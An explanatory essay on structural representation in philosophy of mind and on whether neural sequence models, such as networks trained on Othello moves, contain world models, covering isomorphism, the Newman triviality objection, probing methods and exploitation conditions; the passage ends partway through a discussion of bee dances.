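# Structural representation and the claim that neural networks contain world models

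## What are structural representations and world models?

A structural representation is one whose parts are related to each other in ways that mirror the relations among the things it represents. For example, towns that are near each other on the ground are near each other on a road map. Philosophers of mind use the idea to explain how a brain state could be about something outside the brain without anyone looking at it and interpreting it. Artificial intelligence researchers use a related term, "world model", for an internal stand-in for part of the world that a system can use to predict or decide. The two ideas have come together because researchers have looked inside neural networks trained only to continue sequences, such as lists of game moves or stretches of text, and found patterns that resemble boards, maps and timelines. Whether those patterns should be called world models depends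 largely on what counts as a structural representation.

### What a map is about

A paper map of a region has a vehicle, a content and a target. The vehicle is the physical thing that does the representing, in this case the sheet and its ink. In a brain the vehicle might be a neuron's firing, and in a computer a pattern of numbers. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as a town in one place, a river in another and a road between them. The target is what someone uses the map to deal with on a given occasion, and the map's accuracy depends on how well its content fits that target.

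Content and target usually agree, so they are easy to confuse, but an out-of-date map shows the difference. In *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning*, the philosopher Gabriele Contessa compares a 1930s map of the London Underground with a current one. A traveller using the old map would conclude that no direct train runs between Euston and Oxford Circus, although the Victoria line now links them. The old map's content is a network without that link. If the traveller uses it today, its target is today's network, and the map is wrong about it.

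The philosopher Robert Cummins (1996) built a theory of error on this difference in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*. In his example, a chess program looking ahead needs to represent the board as it would stand after a certain series of moves. It represents another position instead, which happens to be a stalemate, so it rejects a move on false grounds. The target was the position after the moves, and the content was the stalemate. "Error lives in the gap between target and content," Cummins writes. Likewise, a board that researchers report finding in a network can be mistaken only if something determines which board it ought to match.

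### Structural correspondence

Artiga (2024), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, sets out the argument for using maps to understand minds. Maps are about as clear a case of representation as there is, so if a mechanism in the head works the way a map works for its user, there is good reason to think the mechanism represents too. The argument needs an exact account of how a map matches the ground it represents, and the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2018) gives one in *Representation in Cognitive Science*.

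Call the vehicles v₁, v₂ and so on. Let f be a function that assigns to each vehicle a thing in the domain. Let V be a relation among the vehicles and H a relation among the things. There is a structural correspondence between V and H when, for every i and j,

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

The double arrow means "exactly when". Two vehicles stand in relation V exactly when the two things assigned to them stand in relation H.

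For example, a map with a scale of one centimetre to ten kilometres represents three invented towns, Alder, Birch and Cedar, by the points a, b and c. So f(a) is Alder, f(b) is Birch and f(c) is Cedar. Let V be the relation "is less than 4 cm from" between points and H be the relation "is less than 40 km from" between towns.

| Points | Distance on the map | Does V hold? | Towns | Distance on the ground | Does H hold? |
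|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 2 cm | yes | Alder, Birch | 20 km | yes |
| b, c | 3 cm | yes | Birch, Cedar | 30 km | yes |
| a, c | 4.5 cm | no | Alder, Cedar | 45 km | no |

The answers agree in every row. Order makes no difference, and each point is within 4 cm of itself, just as each town is within 40 km of itself. The last row matters as much as the others, because the double arrow requires V to fail wherever H fails. If the printer had put c only 3.5 cm from a, V would hold between a and c while H failed between Alder and Cedar, and the correspondence would be lost. A driver who trusted the sheet and left Alder with fuel for 40 km would run out 5 km short of Cedar.

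The match also depends on f. If we swap two labels on the correct map, so that a goes with Birch and b with Alder, the correspondence fails even though no point has moved. Points b and c are still 3 cm apart, but the towns now assigned to them, Alder and Cedar, are 45 km apart.

In this example a distance stands for a distance, but the definition doesn't require the same relation on both sides. Shea imagines a list of names in which the relative size of the type gives the relative height of the people. Type size is nothing like height, yet the ordering carries over. In the same way, brain cells or numbers in a computer can match a landscape they look nothing like. The function doesn't have to pair vehicles and things one to one either. When it does, the correspondence is an isomorphism. Shea also allows a looser correspondence, a homomorphism, in which two vehicles may go with the same thing,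 as when two brain cells both fire at one spot in a room.

A correspondence alone does not make a representation. Shea uses "structural representation" only for a collection of representations in which a relation among the vehicles *represents* a relation among the things. The list of names qualifies, but only because its maker has stipulated what the type sizes mean. Nobody makes such stipulations for a brain or a trained network. Structural accounts of representation therefore make the stronger claim that in some systems the correspondence itself partly determines the vehicles' content. Almost no theorist thinks correspondence is enough on its own, because correspondences are very easy to find.

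### Reasoning with a stand-in

A correspondence makes it possible to use one object to learn about another, which is called "surrogative reasoning", a term Contessa credits to Chris Swoyer's 1991 work. Suppose someone wants to know whether Alder and Cedar are less than 40 km apart. They can drive the road and read the odometer, or they can measure the distance on the map with a ruler. The ruler gives 4.5 cm, so V fails between a and c. Because V holds exactly when H does, this measurement on the map justifies the conclusion that H fails between Alder and Cedar, which means they are not less than 40 km apart.

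Contessa compares the Underground map with the Underground's logo. Both represent the network, but only the map lets a passenger work out how to get from Holborn to Finsbury Park. Contessa also distinguishes valid from sound inferences of this kind. An inference is valid if it follows from the map on its standard interpretation, and sound if its conclusion is also true of the target. The inference about Euston and Oxford Circus from the 1930s map is valid but no longer sound, because its conclusion is now false.

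In these cases a person does the reasoning, and on Contessa's account a map is always a representation *for* some user. There is no such person inside a head or a network, so some other part of the system has to use the representation. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell calls the question of what acts as the user "still ill-understood".

Philosophers give different accounts of when an inner structure represents a target. For Cummins, content depends on isomorphism itself, and the structure's use determines its target. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) argue in *Structural representations* that the match must be a cause of success. In their view, an inner structure counts as a representation when making it more or less like its target would make the system better or worse at its task. Shea requires that the system's processing be sensitive to a relation between its inner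 states, and that the correspondence between this relation and one in the target help explain how the system achieves its task functions. These are outcomes that the system produces robustly and that selection, learning or design has stabilised.

### Looking inside a sequence model

A sequence model is a program that takes in a series of items, called tokens, and gives a probability for each token that could come next. In a language model, tokens are words or pieces of words. GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). During training, the program receives the beginning of a sequence from its training data and produces probabilities for the next token. An algorithm then adjusts the program's internal settings so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability.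 This process is repeated an enormous number of times. Nobody supplies a description of the world that the sequences are about. If the sequences are records of a board game, each token is a move such as "disc on D3", and the program never receives a picture of the board or the rules.

Modern sequence models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. For a given input, each unit produces a number, its activation, and passes it on to later layers. The network's settings stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input. A layer of three units might respond to one opening with the numbers 0.2, −1.1 and 0.7. These numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in a three-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space, which has one axis per unit. A layer of 500 units has a 500-dimensional activation space. Williams (2025) notes in *Can structural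 correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that the points in such a space stand in relations to one another. Two may be closer to each other than to a third, or one may lie between two others. Relations like these can serve as V in Shea's definition, as distances on paper did for the map.

To find out what information a network's activations carry, researchers train a probe. For example, to test whether a layer holds information about one square of a game board, they run the network on thousands of games and record the layer's activations after each move, along with what was on the square. They then fit the probe, a simple function that is usually a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the state of the square, and test it on games not used in the fitting. If the probe does much better than guessing on those games, the layer carries information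 about the square in a form that is easy to extract.

The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could work out the answer by itself. The board can be reconstructed from the moves and the rules, so an elaborate probe might reconstruct it from a layer that had only preserved the list of moves. Its success would then reflect the probe's computation rather than the network's. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, therefore include the restriction to simple functions in their definition of a world model.

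Even when a simple probe can extract information from a network, the network may not use that information. Li and colleagues describe a case in which one half of a layer contains a world model, but later layers use only the other half. A probe would find the model even though it had no effect on the network's output.

Experimenters can test for this with an intervention, in which they change an activation while the network is running and observe what happens to the output. Li and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose activation tracked whether the review was favourable. The network produced negative text when they held the unit at zero and positive text when they held it at one. So the unit affected the output, though it did not by itself determine the next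 character.

### Two senses of "world model"

The term "world model" has no agreed meaning, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, acknowledges at the outset. Much of the confusion comes from people shifting between two senses of the term.

A static world model is an internal structure that corresponds to the current state or fixed layout of a domain, such as the positions of pieces on a board or the arrangement of cities in a country. Li and colleagues use the term this way, requiring only that the network represent the present state in some nontrivial way and leaving the effects of actions to later work.

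A runnable world model is one that a system can advance from one state to the next. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026) describes it as a model that takes a state s and an action a and returns the next state s′. The system can feed s′ back in with another action to get the state after that, so it can simulate several courses of action and compare their outcomes before acting. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces this older idea to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives there first.

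Mitchell reports a scale, due to the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, that shows how much a static world model can differ from one that can predict change. At the bottom is a table of memorised answers. Next is a flat chart of the solar system, which is enough to answer which planet is closest to the Sun. Predicting where Mercury and Earth will stand relative to each other tomorrow requires something with moving parts, such as an orrery, a clockwork model in which the planets turn about the Sun. An orrery cannot show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier, which requires a simulator that includes the forces. A static world model is like the chart, so finding one in a network does not show that the network can predict how the things it represents will change.

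### The counter and the board

The best-known claim to have found a static world model is that a network trained on Othello moves had developed an internal model of the game. *Beyond World Models* (2025) describes this finding as a landmark. The game also shows why such a claim is hard to assess.

Othello is played on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the middle. Each move adds one disc and flips at least one of the opponent's, and no disc is ever removed, so there are n + 4 discs after n moves. A network that takes in lists of Othello moves could have a unit that only counts the moves. A probe that adds four to this unit's activation would give the number of discs without error. The count would also help the network predict the next move, since its predictions are better if they reflect how many squares are still empty. If the network used the count this way, changing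 the unit's activation from 20 to 40 would shift its predictions. The counter even satisfies the definition of structural correspondence, because one count is higher than another exactly when the corresponding number of discs is higher.

The counter does not represent the board. Black has four legal opening moves, which lead to four different positions, but the counter is at one after any of them. It is a summary statistic, a quantity computed from past inputs that helps prediction, and it would be just as accurate if the discs had no positions on a board.

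Good predictions would not show that a network has a world model either. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and they see little sense in saying that such a program has a model of the game. A legal move in Othello depends on which squares are in line with each other, so a separate reading for each of the 64 squares, though much more than a counter, is not obviously a model of the board if nothing in the network relates the readings to one another. What else must researchers find inside a network before they say that it has a model of the board?

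## Why is a matching structure not enough?

Almost any two collections with the same number of members have some structural correspondence. Finding a matching structure inside a network therefore means little until researchers say which correspondences count. This objection predates electronic computers and began as a criticism of a theory about physics.

### Newman and Goodman

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can know only the structure of things we do not perceive, and nothing about their intrinsic character. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this leaves us with almost no knowledge of them.

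Newman describes a group of people, some of whom know each other, and a drawing with a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who are acquainted. The drawing is isomorphic to the group. Suppose someone claims only that *some* relation among the stones in a heap gives the heap the same structure as the drawing. If there are as many stones as dots, the claim must be true, because we can pair each stone with a different dot and count two stones as related whenever a line joins their dots. This is a relation by Russell's own definition, which treats a relation as the set of pairs it holds between. We therefore learn only how many stones there are from the claim. Likewise, we learn only how many things the unperceived world contains from the claim that it has a certain structure.

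According to *The Allegory of Isomorphism* (Isaac, 2019), Russell wrote to Newman acknowledging the force of Newman's criticism and offered a relation that we could know directly and not just through its structure. How much Russell conceded is open to dispute, since *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (Landini, 2018) argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the letter.

Nelson Goodman's *Languages of Art* (1968) argued against the related idea that a picture represents whatever it resembles. A portrait resembles its sitter as much as the sitter resembles the portrait, yet the sitter does not represent the portrait. *Theories of Pictorial Representation*, a set of lecture notes on the book, also records the point that paintings resemble other paintings more than they resemble anything else. Goodman held that the core of representation is denotation, which *Goodman's Aesthetics*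 (2005) explains as the relation between a label and what it labels, and that no amount of resemblance is enough to establish this relation.

Goodman's objection to resemblance also applies to isomorphism, which is symmetric in a way that representation is not. If a map is isomorphic to a group of towns, the towns are isomorphic to the map, but they don't represent it. Two copies of the map match each other better than either matches the ground, yet neither copy represents the other. Newman objects that there are too many matches, but Goodman's objection would hold even if there were only one.

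### Four macaques and twenty-four pairings

Shea uses a troop of macaques to apply Newman's point to theories of mental content. Four of the macaques are Ada, Bo, Cy and Di, in order of dominance, and H is the relation "outranks". We can pair them however we like with any four vehicles, v₁ to v₄, which could be brain cells or units in a network. We can then define a relation V that holds between two vehicles exactly when the macaque paired with the first outranks the macaque paired with the second.

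| v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | Order in which V ranks the vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Bo | Cy | Di | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄ |
| Cy | Ada | Di | Bo | v₂, v₄, v₁, v₃ |
| Di | Cy | Bo | Ada | v₄, v₃, v₂, v₁ |

In the second row, for example, V holds between v₁ and v₃ because Cy outranks Di. Every row satisfies the definition of structural correspondence, and so would the other 21 of the 24 (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ways of pairing four vehicles with four macaques. Relations other than dominance can be matched too. Four macaques form 16 ordered pairs, counting each animal paired with itself, and a two-place relation can include or omit each pair, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible relations. Under any one pairing of vehicles with macaques, the vehicles have a relation that matches each of these.

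In the example of the three towns, swapping two labels on the map destroyed the correspondence only because V had already been chosen as "is less than 4 cm from". In *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, Shea (2013) says that isomorphism is a very weak requirement between two bare sets, but a very strong one between two sets whose structures are already specified.

Even then, someone has to specify the pairing. Suppose the vehicles are cells firing at 40, 30, 20 and 10 spikes a second, and V is "fires faster than". Only the pairing in the first row of the table works. But a researcher who chooses the pairing after seeing the firing rates can always find one that works, because any four strictly ordered things can be matched in order with any other four. A match is therefore evidence only to the extent that the researcher had reasons, independent of the match, for choosing the relations and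 the pairing.

### What a perfect probe can show

Training a probe amounts to choosing a pairing after seeing the data. Suppose a layer has two units, with activations x₁ and x₂, and a linear probe computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Three inputs produce the activation patterns (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and we arbitrarily label them 5, −2 and 9. Setting b = 5, w₁ = −7 and w₂ = 4 reproduces all three labels exactly. Any other three labels could also be reproduced exactly, with different values of b, w₁ and w₂.

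The general result requires the patterns to be affinely independent, meaning that none of them lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the others. A layer of d units can have up to d + 1 such patterns. Each pattern gives one linear equation in the d weights and the constant b, and affine independence guarantees that these equations have a solution whatever the labels are. With a layer of 500 units, a linear probe could perfectly fit 501 board positions whose patterns are affinely independent, even if the experimenter had labelled them by tossing a coin.

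A new pattern can test the layer because the probe's weights are already fixed. In the two-unit example, the probe's prediction for (1, 1) must be −7 + 4 + 5 = 2. If the correct label is also 2, the layer has passed a test it could have failed. Researchers therefore judge probes on data held out from the fitting.

Held-out data can still mislead when it contains many of the same items as the training data. Suppose a probe is trained to tag each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or some other part of speech. Most words in the test sentences also appear in the training sentences, so a probe that had memorised a tag for each word would score well. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve this way. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags and used that tag every time the word occurred,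 so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, along with an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors and combined them using random settings.

| Probe | Layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
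|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | ELMo, first | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | ELMo, first | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, second | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The real-task scores are nearly identical, so they cannot distinguish ELMo's second layer from random settings, but the control task can. It also shows that the larger probe gained an enormous capacity to memorise along with its tenth of a point on the real task. However, the neural-network probes were more accurate than the simplest ones at finding which word in a sentence another word depends on, and Hewitt and Liang concluded that the simpler probes could not extract some information about syntax.

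*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look little like language: "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that looked the least selective when measured with control tasks and the most selective by another measure, and questions whether success on random tags is due to the probe alone. Low selectivity is best read as a warning that a probe could have memorised its answers, not as evidence that it did.

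### Which matches should count?

Newman anticipated the reply that we should admit only natural relations, such as "is larger than", and exclude arbitrary lists of pairs. His example has four things named a, α, β and γ, and a relation that links a to each of the others but links no other pair. The relation looks fictitious when given as a bare list, but "denoted by letters of different alphabets" is a real relation that links exactly the same pairs. To exclude it, we would have to call it unimportant, and Newman thought it absurd to treat importance as a basic feature of the world. The philosopher David Lewis, by contrast, held in 1984 that some relations simply are privileged over others.

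Shea objects that requiring natural relations on both sides would be too strict. That seems right for neural networks, whose layers respond to weighted sums of activations. A sum such as "three times unit 12 minus unit 407" may drive the output even though no scientist would have picked it out in advance. The requirement would also still allow matches that the system does not use. Vervet monkeys, for example, give different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually found higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so some relation on the calls corresponds to height. Even if that relation were as natural as pitch, the calls would not represent height, because a vervet that hears one responds to that call's own sound and does not compare it with the other two.

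Researchers who study networks usually restrict the mapping instead, by allowing only simple functions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show what happens without that restriction. They examined a test that is stricter than probing. An experimenter runs a network on two inputs, uses a mapping to locate the part of its activations that supposedly carries one variable of some algorithm, and copies that part from one run into the other. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, the network passes. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can pass for any algorithm if the mapping is complicated enough. In practice, they got perfect scores from untrained language models with random settings on a task where the model completes a sentence with the right person's name. Passing an intervention test therefore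 doesn't by itself show that a network implements an algorithm, since a complicated enough mapping can perform the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network.

Linear mappings avoid this result, but it would be odd if information had to be linear to be real. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the usual rationale for linear mappings, that information a linear function can extract is probably easy for the rest of the system to read. It calls this a decent heuristic but cites small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose representations are plainly non-linear. It reported no known case in a pretrained large language model as of August 2025. Simplicity is therefore a proxy for whether later processing can access the information, which is harder to measure. Sutter and colleagues also found that the mapping needed for a perfect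 score became simpler during training, so the complexity of the mapping is worth reporting alongside the score.

Isaac thinks the triviality objection rests on a confusion. On Isaac's view, calling a map isomorphic to a region is a kind of allegory. The mathematics guides what we look for, but neither the map nor the region is a mathematical object, and the claim means nothing until we specify which structure we mean. For instance, the whole numbers and the fractions can be paired one to one, but not in a way that preserves their usual order, because there is always another fraction between any two. Someone could invent a new order for the fractions that does match, but that would not answer a question about the usual order.

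Isaac also requires a reason to expect the match, such as a mechanism that produces it. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in cats' visual cortex in the 1950s, they knew that the eye's wiring carried the visual scene there, but not which features of it the cells responded to. They tried spots of light and dark without success. Then a slide slipped too far in the projector, a line moved across the cat's view, and a cell fired. They had to discover the structure rather than stipulate it.

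Isaac's conditions are good discipline for experimenters, and they answer the macaque construction, where the recipe for V guarantees success. They help less with neural networks, because every network, even an untrained one, has a mechanism that carries structure from its inputs to its activations. Hewitt and Liang's probe read parts of speech from an untrained network with 96.3 per cent accuracy. The conditions establish when an investigator is entitled to assert a match, but not whether the match matters to the system that contains it, which is why Shea and others look at how the system uses it.

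### A definition with conditions attached

Li and colleagues try to build protection against trivial matches into the definition of a world model. Their definition starts from two routes to the same place:

```
X --f₁--> Z --f₂--> Y
↑         |
α         g
|         ↓
W --φ₁--> M
```

For a network that predicts Othello moves, W is the world, in this case the game as played. The observation function α turns the game into the network's input X, which is the list of moves. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the list into the activations Z of some layer, and the rest of the network, f₂, turns those into the output Y, which consists of probabilities for the next move. M is the proposed world model, here a set of 64 values giving the state of each square. The function φ₁ reads those values directly off the game, and g is a probe that reads them off the activations. The layer contains the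 world model M when

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

where the right-hand side means "apply α, then f₁, then g". In other words, looking at the board gives the same 64 values as writing down the moves, running the network up to that layer and applying the probe. Mathematicians say that such a diagram commutes. Real networks make mistakes, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation.

Both φ₁ and g must come from classes of simple functions chosen beforehand. Otherwise we could pick any g, call its output M, and define φ₁ as the path from the world through the network and g to M, so every network would count as modeling everything. For g, the class is usually the linear functions. For φ₁, which maps from the world itself, Li and colleagues suggest functions that a person can understand, a criterion they admit is vague.

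The equation can still hold for uninteresting reasons, so the proposed definition adds a condition to rule out each one. A world model is *learned* only if no comparably simple function could compute M directly from the input. This condition excludes the unit that only counts moves. If each move enters the network as a row of zeros with a single one, the sum of all the entries is the number of moves, so a linear function of the input gives the number of discs. Disc colours are different because flips depend on combinations of moves.

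Their most striking example comes from dynamical systems. Suppose a network receives a pendulum's position ten times a second and learns to predict the next reading. The pendulum's state consists of two numbers, position and velocity. Suppose also that the network's activations form a smooth copy of the space of states, although it received only positions. The network may not have inferred this structure, because the readings can already contain it. Floris Takens published a theorem in 1980 showing that if the state has n dimensions then, under mild conditions, windows of 2n + 1 successive readings form such a copy. Five readings are enough for the pendulum, so a layer that only stored the last five would contain a copy of its state space. The copy in the raw readings may be bent, so a linear probe for velocity might fail there and succeed on the activations. In that case the network would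 at least have straightened out what the data contained. Li and colleagues raise a similar doubt about whether language models learn geography or find it ready-made in statistics about which words occur together.

Simple functions of the input are hard to compare with simple functions of the activations when the two differ greatly in dimension, because a linear probe with more weights can fit more. For such cases, Li and colleagues adapt an idea from Hewitt and Liang by replacing f₁ with a random function and training a new probe on its output. If that probe fails, f₁ was probably doing something substantial. For Othello, this control seems more useful than random tags, because whole positions seldom recur after the opening and memorising them would help a probe little in new games.

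A world model is *emergent* if no simple function could read M from the output. This sense of the word is unrelated to abilities that appear suddenly in training. The condition excludes models that the task makes almost unavoidable. If engineers train a network to judge whether a review is favourable, we should expect to find that judgement in its last layers. Likewise, we would learn little from a probe for which Othello squares are legal to play, since a good set of next-move probabilities already shows this.

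Neither condition says whether the rest of the network uses M, so Li and colleagues define a *causal* world model as well. Choose some feature A of the output, such as whether the predicted move is in a corner, and let h be the function that extracts it. The model is causal when there is a function φ₂ from M to A such that

h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g

and the feature varies from one input to another. Running the rest of the network and extracting the feature then gives the same result as working it out from M. If M settles the entire output, the model is causally complete, which they expect only in networks trained on small artificial tasks.

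Whether this equation holds can depend on which activations it is tested on. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a layer with an idle half, the half in use also encodes the board. The two halves agree in every ordinary game, so a probe on the idle half will satisfy the equation. Only an intervention that makes the halves disagree will show that the network doesn't use what the probe reads. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing the equation on activations that no input produces.

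Some trivial cases still meet all these conditions. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows why the causal condition relies on g being simple. A more serious problem for a structural account is that a summary statistic can pass. For example, a unit might track how many discs are black. This number is hard to compute from the list of moves because discs flip, the next-move probabilities do not simply reveal it, and later layers might well use it to predict what a losing player will do. It could then be learned, emergent and causal, yet it would not give the position of any disc. Unrelated readings of the 64 squares can pass too. The equations cover the values that a probe recovers from the activations, but not whether any relation among those activations affects what the network does next.

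## What does it take for a system to use a structure?

A road map left in the glove box still matches the roads, but it doesn't affect where the car goes. Structural accounts of representation therefore require a system to exploit a correspondence, which roughly means that the system succeeds at its tasks because of the correspondence. Philosophers have defined this requirement in several ways, some so weak that a thermostat would satisfy them.

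### Doing the job of a map

The philosopher William Ramsey asked in 2007 what job an inner state must do to count as a representation. Morgan's *Representations gone mental* (2013) illustrates the question with kidneys. If a physiologist announced that kidneys use representations to filter blood, and then described only nephrons and hormones, we would accept the explanation of the filtering but still wonder what was representational about it. Facchin's *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* gives the example of a gun's firing pin. The pin's position reliably correlates with the trigger's, and gunmakers include the pin for that reason, but the pin only passes on a push and doesn't represent the trigger.

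Paweł Gładziejewski takes the job description from paper maps. It has four parts, which Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, illustrates with a map of Europe:

1. The structure is similar to its target. The dots on the map are arranged like the cities.
2. The system exploits the similarity to guide its actions. A traveller plans a route from the map, and a more accurate map makes for a better plan.
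3. The system can use the structure offline, when the target is not acting on it. Someone in Sydney can plan a trip around Europe.
4. The system can detect errors in the structure. A traveller who keeps getting lost concludes that the map is wrong.

In its weaker form, offline use means that no causal chain runs from the target both to the structure and to the part of the system that uses it. In its stronger form, the whole system has no causal contact with the target. Some philosophers think the fourth condition is unnecessary.

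Gładziejewski and Miłkowski call similarity the "fuel of success". They hold that success must depend on how good the match is. This view relies on an interventionist account of causes, in which A is causally relevant to B if intervening on A would change B.

They argue that detectors are different, and Facchin reconstructs the argument with a thermostat. Suppose the thermostat contains a metal strip that gets longer as it warms. "Longer than" among the states of the strip then matches "hotter than" among room temperatures. Now imagine a scrambled strip, made of some odd material, with the heater's switch rewired to suit it:

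| Room temperature | Ordinary strip | Scrambled strip | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 °C | 50.0 mm | 50.2 mm | high |
| 20 °C | 50.1 mm | 50.0 mm | low |
| 23 °C | 50.2 mm | 50.1 mm | off |

The scrambled strip is longest when the room is coldest and shortest at 20 °C, so the order of its lengths no longer matches the order of the temperatures. The room stays just as comfortable, because each length still occurs at only one temperature and still produces the right setting. So even before the scrambling, the thermostat was using only the individual states of the strip, not the relation between them.

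### Sensitivity and significance

For Shea, a correspondence is exploitable only if the system's processing is systematically sensitive to the relation V between the vehicles and the matching relation H is significant to the system. The system exploits the correspondence when the match also directly explains how the system performs its task functions.

Processing is sensitive to a relation if the relation causally affects it. Processing in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation, responds to which cells activate which others, but not to the cells' colour or their position in the layer. A correspondence based on colour or position would therefore not count, however exact. "Systematically" means that the relation has the same effect whichever vehicles stand in it. If the relation comes in degrees, such as a gap of one, two or three milliseconds between the firing of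 two cells, the effect should vary with the degree in an orderly way.

The relation must also exist independently of how later processing responds to the vehicles. Suppose a program has a look-up table with a separate response for each of fifty symbols. We could call two symbols "related" whenever the table gives them similar responses, and this relation might well match something in the world. The psychologist Randy Gallistel allows correspondences that hold only through an interpreting code of this kind. Shea thinks this is too liberal, because it again allows the invented relations that made correspondence trivial. The restriction matters for neural networks because an investigator could always define a relation between activations by what later layers do with them.

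Significance applies to the represented side of the correspondence. The pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London match the towns and rivers of India under some mapping, but the Survey of India was a major achievement because it produced maps that were useful. People could easily judge distance on the sheets, and it matched distance on the ground, which mattered to the colonial government. Which relations are significant depends on the system's task functions. A food reward can make reaching a certain place a task function for a rat, but it is less clear which outcomes qualify for a trained network.

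Finally, the explanation of success must be direct. Suppose the links between a rat's cells happened to match differences in brightness between places slightly better than they matched distances. They would still represent distance, because the rat gets to its food by covering ground efficiently, and brightness could help explain this only because it is correlated with distance.

### How a rat plans a route

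A rat's hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. One cell might fire only in the top right corner of a box, and another only halfway down the left side. Together the cells accurately indicate where the rat is, but Shea points out that this does not amount to a map. A rat could learn to press a lever whenever the top-right cell fires without using any relation between cells. The cells are also not laid out like the places, so neighbouring cells need not fire for neighbouring places.

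The relation that matters is co-activation. Cells for nearby places tend to activate each other, probably because they fired one after another as the rat explored. When the rat is resting, cells fire in sequences that match routes it has taken. Just before it sets off, they also fire in sequences that match the route it is about to take, often towards a place where it has found food.

For example, suppose a rat is at its nest and has found food at a place F. One chain of cells runs from the nest through A and B to F in three steps, and another runs through C, D and E to F in four. If each step corresponds to about the same distance, the rat can use the time a chain takes to run as a stand-in for the length of the walk. It will take the shorter path if it chooses the route whose chain finishes sooner.

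This meets Shea's conditions. Processing is sensitive to co-activation, nearness matters to an animal that has to reach its food, and the match between co-activation and nearness helps explain how the rat gets there efficiently from many starting points. Shea concludes that when one place cell activates another, this represents that the two places are close together. This conclusion depends partly on a simplification, because experiments have recorded the sequences but Shea only supposes that the rat compares them and picks the shortest. In most models, activity instead spreads outwards from the cell for the rewarded place along many paths at once, but co-activation would still stand in for nearness.

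If co-activation carries content, a cell could represent a place that it had never responded to. Shea argues that if a new cell were linked to the cells for A and B but did not respond to the rat's actual position, it would represent somewhere near A and B because of those links alone. An unlabelled dot on a map likewise represents a place by its distance from the other dots. A detector cannot gain content this way, because its content depends on its correlation with a condition in the world.

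### A car steered by a card

In Cummins's simpler case, a driverless car carries a card with a winding slot cut into it. A pin in the slot is linked to the front wheels, so the car steers right when the slot bends right. Cog wheels on the rear axle pull the card along as the car moves. If one centimetre of card corresponds to one metre of track, a bend that begins three metres along the track needs a bend in the slot that begins three centimetres along the card. With the right card, the car follows the track without touching the sides.

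Shea adds to the example a designer who built the car to reach the end of the track, and a mechanism that sets the pin at the correct point in the slot wherever the car starts. Reaching the end is then a task function. The car relies on correlations between the pin's initial position and the car's starting place, and between the turning of the cogs and the distance travelled. It also relies on a structural correspondence. The mechanism gets no information about the car's position after the start, so the pin reaches the next bend on time only because the bends on the card are spaced like those on the track.

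If a sensor constantly tracked the car's position and moved the pin to match, the car would no longer be using the card as a structure, even though the card and its slot were unchanged. Each pin position would just trigger a steering angle, as each length of the strip triggers a heater setting. So whether a system exploits a correspondence can depend on what other information it receives. The same may be true of a network that receives the whole list of moves at every step and could work out the board from scratch each time.

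The car satisfies Shea's conditions but not Gładziejewski's, which include that a system can detect errors in its representation and can use the representation offline. When the car hits a wall, nothing in it registers that the card is wrong. Morgan, discussing Ramsey's version of the car, adds that its groove can't be used offline because it works only while the car is moving.

### Orderly signals without a used relation

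Some families of signals look like maps but do not work like them. A honeybee returning from a source of nectar performs a waggle dance. The number of waggles increases with the distance to the nectar, and the angle of the dance indicates the direction, so similar dances correspond to similar places. In *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, Shea calls such a family "organised", a term from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith.

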